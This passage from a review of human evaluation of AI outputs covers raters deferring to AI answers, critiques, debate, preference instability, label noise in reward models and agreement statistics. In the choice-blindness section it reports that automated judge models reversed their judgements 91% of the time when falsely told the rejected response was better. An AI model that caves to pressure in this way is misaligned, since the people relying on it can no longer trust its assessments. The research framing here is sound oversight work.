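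For each question, participants first used a slider to say how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and its reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (the actual figure was 75%). About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. Everyone then adjusted the slider, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using a chatbot, and gave a final judgement.

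Average accuracy was 0.73 with the research questions and 0.74 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than the 0.75 a person would have scored by accepting every answer. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, although the increase was larger when it was right.

The participants' notes suggest this happened because many took the absence of contrary evidence as support. One wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct". The research questions didn't help much. Experts reviewed those written for the wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

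Confirmation bias fits these notes well, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. Easily found sources may be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people could have grown surer of the wrong answer without seeing GPT-4's. A randomised group that did the same research without an AI answer would have tested this.

The closest comparison is a group of ten people who worked without AI help, described in a longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). They also averaged 0.73, but the team did not assign them at random, and ten people give only a rough estimate. Their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 0.90 and 0.88, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 0.50 and 0.58.

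When raters all use the same AI model, combining their votes can improve accuracy less. If three people are each right 73% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 82% of the time. If all three follow the same model, the majority is right only as often as the model. Agreement among raters who have seen the same suggestion is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Bowman and colleagues found a similar pattern on exam questions, where combining votes added 8.8 points for people alone and only 2.6 for people with the model. On the story questions, though, combining votes helped people with the model more than people alone.

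Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple forms of help and questions with two possible answers, and note that experts might resist the bias better than lay people. They also changed the instructions and pay partway through. In the first wave of 67 people, those with research questions did slightly worse than those without. In the second wave of 39, who earned $15 extra for each correct answer, the two groups showed no clear difference. The model is also old. A current one would probably write better research questions, but its wrong answers might be harder to recognise.

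### Reviewing suggested labels

Recchia and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes on each question, but raters who review suggested labels usually have far less time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they could control which ones were wrong.

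Each person checked ten tables. Beck and colleagues randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether people who rejected a suggestion had to type in the correct figure, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Neither the quality of the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a clear difference. The first result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a few early successes don't keep raters from noticing later errors. But three tables may be too few for raters to form an opinion of the AI, and a small bonus for the top tenth is a weak incentive.

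Having to type in the correct figure made people reject fewer suggestions. Beck and colleagues point out that the extra effort led people to accept more errors, but it also led them to reject fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to click, and accuracy did not differ in the statistical model that adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject suggestions (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them worse at telling right from wrong. That shift is still a problem where missed errors can do serious harm, as with drug warnings. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, but they did not test this.

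Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey about attitudes. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, which also favoured sceptics. If 95% were right, as they might be with a good model, sceptics could lose more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by catching wrong ones. Choosing only sceptical raters would therefore be premature.

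The kind of error mattered far more than any of the experimental changes. People caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Only 21% correctly judged a suggestion that was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt. Researchers who use suggested labels can find out by withholding them from a random subset of their raters.

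### Help from critiques

Critiques have a better record. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that raters who saw a model's criticisms of an answer reported more flaws, including more serious ones, and gave lower scores than raters who worked alone. They took only slightly longer. But they may have reported more flaws because they noticed more or because they became more willing to criticize, and they edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms that they used.

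McAleese and colleagues made a stronger case because they had planted errors to find. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on code. To collect training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT, described each bug, and rated critiques partly by whether they mentioned it. In tests on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's real output, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked without them.

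These reviewers were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, but they removed some of its false alarms. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unaided people. They often deleted its comments but added their own less often. Programmers can often recognise a false alarm, but the arrangement doesn't work when reviewers can't, as is often the case with lay readers of medical answers.

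The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. This comparison is biased toward the critiques, because the 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from answers rated flawless in general. Nobody independently established how many of the new complaints were justified. Still, some of the flawless ratings were surely wrong, and critiques are an easy way to choose which ones to check again.

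### Help from opposing arguments

In a debate, two people or two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, who must defend the wrong answer half the time.

Two of the main experiments used stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested both human and AI debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) measured how often human judges were wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market, and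 asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate.

| Experiment | Judges right after debate | Judges right after hearing one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

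Debate beat the single adviser in three of the four comparisons. In the other one, the AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and often repeated themselves. The single AI adviser was also bad at arguing for wrong answers, so the judge could resist it more easily.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compares the mistakes judges made after hearing one adviser with those they made after hearing a debate. With one adviser, judges most often erred because they failed to draw out the key evidence. In debates, the opponent had a reason to supply that evidence, and most errors occurred because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

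Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement, but the judges started below chance, and their final 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages suggest groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that size the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance. When several judges' votes were combined, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy further.

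Debate may also help people who start with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In both groups, people judged factual claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser, and fewer changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

All these comparisons use an adviser who is wrong half the time, so a judge who believes everything scores 50%. A real AI system is meant to give the right answer, and a judge who always believes a system that is right 75% of the time scores 75%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using a method like debate did better than judges who only heard a modern model defend its own answer.

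Their own preliminary experiment came close to such a test. They had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about four questions each, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. This four-point gain could be due to chance. But when the model's own answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments did clearly better. The model was wrong on only one question in four, so even a large improvement on those questions would raise overall accuracy by just a few points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it should be repeated in a study designed to test it.

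### Which parts of the advice to show

A rating page can show the model's verdict, confidence, reasoning, evidence, or some combination of these. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several combinations with no help. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict with reasoning and evidence cut the odds of a correct judgement by about 54%. The reduction was 47% when the page also showed the model's confidence, and 30% when it showed only the verdict and confidence. A verdict alone, or reasoning and evidence without a verdict, did less measurable damage, though raters still did somewhat worse than without help. As with the AI explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, a wrong verdict seems to be more dangerous when it comes with reasoning and evidence than when it is shown alone.

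Showing people more than one AI answer can still help them mainly when the AI is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions in a low-confidence subset. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The same study tested splitting each problem into smaller questions that people answered without seeing the model's answers. This avoided the lopsided pattern but removed most of the benefit. When the model was right, people who worked on the smaller questions were 25.1 points less accurate than those who saw the two answers, which puts them about 8 points below people with no help. Designers who hide the model's answer to prevent deference should therefore check that the help still benefits raters.

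### Judging before seeing the advice

Raters should anchor less on an AI system's suggestion if they commit to their own answer before seeing it. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people worked less well with an AI system when they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves.

*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes a related step in EvaluLLM, a tool for checking automated judges. Users pick the best output with the models' names hidden, and the tool then reports how often they agreed with the automated judge. The eight practitioners the team interviewed wanted this feedback while they were still reviewing, but showing it after every item would let the judge's preferences influence the next choice. The team did not test whether the blind review made anyone more accurate.

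Having raters commit to an answer before they see the AI's is not enough by itself. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment gave their own probabilities before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they were still no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer it gave. Raters whose first answer is a guess have little reason to stick with it when the AI disagrees.

Recording raters' answers before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to measure what the advice changed. If 60 of 100 judgements are right before the advice and 75 after it, the advice may have corrected 15 wrong judgements and done no harm, or corrected 35 and made 20 right ones wrong. Knowing which happened helps researchers decide whether to keep offering the advice. They can also use the unaided answers as an independent comparison for an automated judge.

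### Letting people decide what matters

In the prototype Dietz describes in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a person decides which pieces of information a good answer needs, and a language model only checks whether each answer contains them. Dietz proposes this division of work, arguing that people who check a model's verdicts tend to approve them automatically, while people who must give a long answer a single score unaided get tired and miss details.

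An expert reads anonymous answers in random order, then highlights important passages or types notes. Each piece of information, which Dietz calls a nugget, goes into one of three groups: must have, should have or avoid. The model rewrites the expert's note as a clear question, which the expert can edit. Before saving the question, the expert can see which answers match it and which passages the model relied on. The model then checks every answer against the full list, and the tool calculates scores from the matches.

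For the patient with the sore back, a pharmacist might list the interaction between ibuprofen and lisinopril as a must-have, stretching exercises as a should-have, and any advice to exceed the labeled dose as something to avoid. The long answer would then fail because it lacks the interaction warning, however well written it was. The pharmacist would have to notice the interaction only once, and could reuse the list to judge each new model's answer to the same question.

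The design should reduce anchoring, because the expert writes down what matters before the model makes any suggestion. But Dietz describes a prototype and reports no user study, so nobody yet knows whether it produces better rankings than ordinary rating or saves experts' time. The expert also starts by reading AI answers, and may not notice if all of them omit a warning. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that experts write some criteria before seeing any output, which would help with this.

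In the last stage, the expert checks whether the resulting ranking fits their impression of the systems and can change the weights of the nuggets. This check can expose a badly worded nugget, but the expert could also adjust the weights until a favorite system wins. Settling the nuggets and their weights on one set of answers, then scoring a fresh set, would prevent that.

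## Testing whether a judgement is stable

A rating page collects an answer from everyone, including people who had no opinion before they saw the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the earlier answers poorly predicted the later ones, which suggested that many people had no real view and had just picked an answer. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option greatly changes the pattern of answers.

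The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in 1995. People often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. They choose differently when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. Preference reversals, in which someone chooses A but rates B higher, are another sign of this. A rater without a settled view may sincerely prefer the short answer about ibuprofen just after reading three rambling answers, and an hour later sincerely find the long one more thorough.

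Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems affect chatbot ratings, and that RLHF treats those ratings as settled preferences. A non-attitude contains no information about a rater's values, so they suggest excluding it or giving it less weight. A constructed preference contains some information, and a better question might draw out more. If the instrument is at fault, perhaps because raters misread the scale, researchers should fix it. A settled preference stays the same after a delay and a change of wording, and can go into the training data as it is. All of these produce the same click, so researchers have to ask more than once to tell them apart.

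### Four ways to ask again

| Test | What a changed answer suggests | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item later | No view, a weak view or carelessness | People who remember their first answer, or who always pick the longer one |
| Reword the item | The wording is driving the answer | A rewording that also changes the meaning |
| Swap the order of the two outputs | A habit of picking one side | One swap can't separate a habit from a random click |
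| Ask about related items | No coherent standard | Differences between the items that justify different answers |

None of these tests catches a lack of measurement invariance, since a rater can misread "helpful" in the same way every time.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in another session. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate a rater's consistency, but a rater who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. That many repeats can show whether a dataset has a problem, but they are a weak basis for dismissing a rater.

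Researchers can save time by combining tests, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI responses were, then judged some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. If a score changed, either the delay or the new order could be responsible. The study also included pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 judgements of these gave the maximum similarity score. Checks like this make inattention a less likely explanation for changed scores.

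### The same choice, twenty times

The most thorough retest comes from medical ethics. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their details rearranged.

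People made their usual choice about 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided opinion. The usual choice is whichever patient a person chose more often, so someone tossing a coin twenty times would average about 59%. Most people therefore had real leanings even on the controversial pairs, although only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. People may have seemed more consistent than they were because they could have recognised the pairs after a few sessions. The analysis also excluded another 30 people who answered fewer than half of the questions, and they may have been less consistent.

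On the controversial pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. They also changed more often when the two patients scored about equally on the priorities the team had inferred from their choices. That link may be partly an artifact of the method, because the data used to infer the priorities included the repeated pairs. Still, both results suggest that people change their choices mainly when the decision is close.

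There is less evidence about AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

Changes of mind can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the plot, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries and 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often used much the same sequence of labels but started each one a step earlier or later. Counting changed labels would have missed this pattern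 and made the labelling look like guesswork, though results from one expert can't show how common such patterns are.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues searched each dataset for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

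The PRISM figure is a poor measure of instability, because the search matched prompts rather than responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have had good reason to prefer one of them.

The researchers then examined 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as faults of the instrument and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

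The coders based these labels largely on the content. If they couldn't think of a reason to care about a greeting, they called a changed score a non-attitude. But the rater may have had a reason the coders couldn't see, such as something in the surrounding conversation. For example, "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" got similar polite responses both times, which scored 100 and 50, but the advice before it may have been better the first time. The 44 cases also can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

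PluriHarms tested whether rewording a prompt changes people's scores, using three pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A difference that large is hard to justify, but one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. Some of the 16.7% may therefore come from the ordinary imprecision of a 100-point scale rather than from the wording.

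### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 labels. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts (28 of 150), though no one would apply both filters at once.

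The more consistent half's average harm rating was 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points. The flips would probably also be rarer in an ordinary dataset, because PluriHarms deliberately favors borderline prompts. The target was to take 64% of its prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where a small shift in the panel can change the majority.

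A bigger problem is that this measure of inconsistency uses no repeated items. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as child harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores.

Suppose one rater scores five prompts about child safety 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 as the requests get worse, while another gives all five a 95. If both spread their scores similarly across the whole dataset, the second counts as more consistent, although the first may be judging more carefully. Strict raters may also bunch their scores near the top of the scale in every serious theme, which would make them count as more consistent and could explain part of the link between consistency and severity.

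Filtering out inconsistent raters could easily remove legitimate views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, which makes it less likely that the filter disproportionately removes a particular demographic group. It still removes permissive raters more than strict ones. Li and colleagues found that adapting automated predictions to individual raters made them more accurate, which would not happen if the ratings were random. Part of that improvement may come from learning how each person uses the scale, but the disagreement clearly has some structure.

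A fairer filter would use true repeats and include prompts that nearly everyone considers harmless or harmful. A person who often reverses their answers on those prompts is probably not reading. Researchers could then publish the results with and without the people they removed, and check whether those people's answers leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting of this kind produces better reward models.

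### Secretly swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of AI responses from a public RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the response they had chosen, and they had to explain why they chose it. For four pairs per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

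People did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate of 87%. One person chose an explanation that linked Lucifer to Venus, the morning star. When shown the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the same person praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Someone who chose for a good reason could still fail to object because they forgot the text, missed the change or decided not to mention it. The page showed only one response, and people who suspected a glitch may have written something just to move on. In total, 40% of participants showed some sign of having noticed, including those who revealed it only in a questionnaire afterwards.

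Their written reasons are more informative:

| What the reason referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the person had chosen | 34.5% |
| The response the page had swapped in | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

People drew on their original choice more often than on the substitute, so many remembered something about why they had made it. Language models did most of this coding, with some manual checks, so the shares are approximate. The 21% who justified the substitute are better evidence of construction. In earlier work with faces, swaps affected people's later choices, so a false report of a preference can help to create that preference.

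The pairs were also hard to judge. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance, and a person with a slight preference has little reason to object when their choice is swapped. Wu did not ask anyone to judge a pair again. People who missed the swap might still make the same choice a week later, which would mean the choice was stable.

Automated judges also reversed their judgements when challenged. Wu told thirteen language models, now outdated, that the response they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model reversed its judgement 91% of the time.

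### Swapped labels in training

Wu also examined how wrong labels affect reward models, using the same RLHF dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels, then trained one model with 86 million parameters and another with 2 billion. Both are far smaller than most reward models in commercial use.

The reward margin is the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. The small model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher, fell much more slowly. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only when 50% were reversed, because the labels then hold no information.

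The Bradley-Terry model explains most of the difference. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B, which means a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If 20% of the labels get reversed, A's share becomes

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The margin has halved, but A still wins. Random reversals pull every pair towards an even split without changing the winner until half of the labels are wrong.

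A smaller margin is therefore not necessarily harmful. If every gap shrinks by the same proportion, the model still ranks the responses in the same order. But with 10% of the labels reversed, the small model changed which response it ranked higher in 11% of the test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. Picking helped less as more labels were wrong, and didn't help at all when half were wrong. A developer who looked only at the faulty model's own scores would still have seen the picks improve, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of responses.

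Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest pairs did far more damage than reversing the 30% on the clearest pairs. Raters waver most on close pairs, but a wavering rater is closer to tossing a coin, which reverses about half of those labels and leaves no consistent error to learn. Wu reversed all of them, so the result doesn't show how much damage wavering would do. The 91% from the first experiment doesn't show how many labels are wrong either, because the page swapped the responses after participants had chosen, and ordinary rating pages don't swap anything. Repeated judgements would estimate the real error rate better.

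### Response time and agreement

Since people waver on close choices, it would help to know which ones those were. Psychologists have long observed that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model explains this by assuming that a person accumulates evidence until one option is far enough ahead, which takes longer when the options are nearly equal.

Response times could change which answer wins. If 60 raters slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B, A wins the vote, but B may have the higher average value. If B's supporters decided quickly, that would suggest their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to combine choices and response times to recover the average preference of such a mixed group without identifying the raters. Standard preference datasets don't yet include response times,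 though they would be easy to record. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that using both choices and response times worked clearly better than using choices alone on image-preference benchmarks.

A test on text was less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to put a larger gap between the scores of two responses when the preference for one over the other seemed stronger. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings of every pair of chatbot responses, and tried three signs of preference strength. The table compares how these models and ordinarily trained ones scored on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

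| Sign of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points better |
| The rater's own label, "clear" or "slight" | 0.6 points better (could be chance) |
| A fast response | No useful signal |

Kaufmann and colleagues compared response times only within the same rater, but the times still didn't help with real data. They suggest that the recorded times were too long because raters also had to judge several separate qualities and explain their choices before they finished. This is plausible, and recording the moment of the choice separately could test it. In simulations, their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data, but the simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce faster choices, which the real data did not confirm. Raters who don't read can also respond quickly, so response time alone may not distinguish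 a strong preference from a careless click.

Agreement worked better, matching ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, but each pair needs several ratings. Agreement can also mislead, since four raters may all choose A because of one typo in B that none of them cares much about.

### When unstable choices are still useful

Defenders of current practice can reply that preference models never required people to be consistent. In a random-utility model, such as Thurstone's or Bradley and Terry's, an option's appeal varies from one occasion to the next. If a rater picks A three times out of four, the model treats this as a modest preference for A. Such a rater gives the same answer on two occasions only

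0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time. A retest would make this rater look almost as unreliable as someone tossing a coin, who would match 50% of the time, yet the preference is real. The results from Boerstler and colleagues fit this account, since people changed their minds more when the options were close.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept the reply for constructed preferences that vary because people weigh legitimate considerations differently on different days. They reject it for non-attitudes and for choices that depend on wording or position. The direction of the errors matters more than whether raters have a view. Suppose 60 of 100 raters have a view and 75% of them prefer A, so A gets 45 votes. If the other 40 choose at random, A gets about 20 more and wins with about 65, which is the right order but understates the gap. If those 40 all pick B because it is longer, A loses by 45 to 55.

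Researchers can correct for such a habit if they know about it and include a term for it in their statistical model, as Arena does for length and position. The correction is harder when the habit depends on wording, because few datasets include the same item in two versions. How stable judgements need to be also depends on what the developer wants to learn. A ranking of models needs only a stable average, because random changes by individuals largely cancel out. But a chatbot that adapts to each user needs that user's own preferences to be stable, which one answer per question can't show.

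## Calculating agreement and reliability

Raters who are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Counting how often their labels match is a simple way to measure this, but the count depends heavily on how common each label is.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot answers "safe" or "unsafe" and agree on 90. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares this with the agreement they would reach by chance if each used the two labels equally often as before but assigned them at random:

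κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce.

If both raters call 45 answers safe and 45 unsafe, and each flags five answers that the other calls safe, each says "safe" half of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

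Now suppose both call 90 answers safe, and the ten disagreements again split evenly. Each rater says "safe" 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

The table adds a case between the two. Agreement on "unsafe" is the share of all flags that fell on answers both raters flagged.

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | They disagree | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "unsafe" |
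|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0% |

Statisticians call a low kappa alongside high agreement the kappa paradox, but the low value in the last row reflects a real problem. The raters never agreed that an answer was unsafe, and their 90% agreement comes entirely from answers that neither flagged. In a study of rare harms, this is the most important failure. The exact kappa value means little, though, because it depends on only ten flags. If one of the disagreements became a shared flag, kappa would rise to 0.13.

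Kilem Gwet's AC1 coefficient makes a smaller allowance for chance than kappa does when one label dominates. With two labels, it sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of "unsafe" labels. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials and concluded that AC1 is always an appropriate choice. The evaluators agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The advice is risky for rare harms, since AC1 is 0.89 in the last row of the table. In the paper's own data, one evaluator never chose "community", so the three never agreed that a trial had randomised communities.

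It is safer to publish the counts along with the agreement on each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly recommends calculating kappa for each category. To find out whether raters can recognise a rare harm, researchers also need a sample with many suspected cases.

### More raters and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If four of five raters call an answer safe, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so that answer's agreement is 60%. Different people can rate different answers, as long as every answer gets the same number of ratings.

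Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha works with missing ratings and lets researchers choose how much each disagreement counts. Fleiss' kappa gives a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 the same weight as one between 1 and 5. The interval version of alpha squares the difference between the scores, so the first disagreement counts as 1 and the second as 16.

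The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. It has several versions. Suppose one rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency ICC is 1, because the raters order and space the answers identically. The absolute-agreement ICC is 0.33, because the second rater scores every answer two points higher. Consistency is enough for ranking models if both raters score all of them, but a release decision that requires an average score of 4 needs absolute agreement.

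The table condenses a guide from Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

| Rating design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| The same two raters, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| The same two raters, continuous scores | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Three or more ratings per item, unordered labels | Fleiss' kappa |
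| Three or more ratings per item, ordered or continuous scores | Alpha with a matching distance |
| Missing ratings, or a varying number per item | Alpha |

### Thresholds are conventions

Many papers use Landis and Koch's 1977 scale to describe rater agreement, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. Krippendorff's stricter thresholds are 0.80 for reliable conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Yet *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2023) called agreement on generated images high when alpha was above 0.4.

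The choice of coefficient can also determine whether a study meets a reliability threshold. In *ChiEngMixBench* (2026), three people scored 100 outputs on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.92 when the calculation treated the scale as evenly spaced and 0.77 when it used only the order of the points, so the same ratings pass Krippendorff's stricter threshold under the first calculation and fail it under the second. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so AC1 needs its own standards.

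The minimum acceptable alpha depends on how the ratings will be used. An alpha of 0.5 may be fine if researchers will average thousands of ratings to compare two models, but it is far too low if one person's label will decide whether a medical answer reaches patients.

### Reliability reporting in agent evaluation

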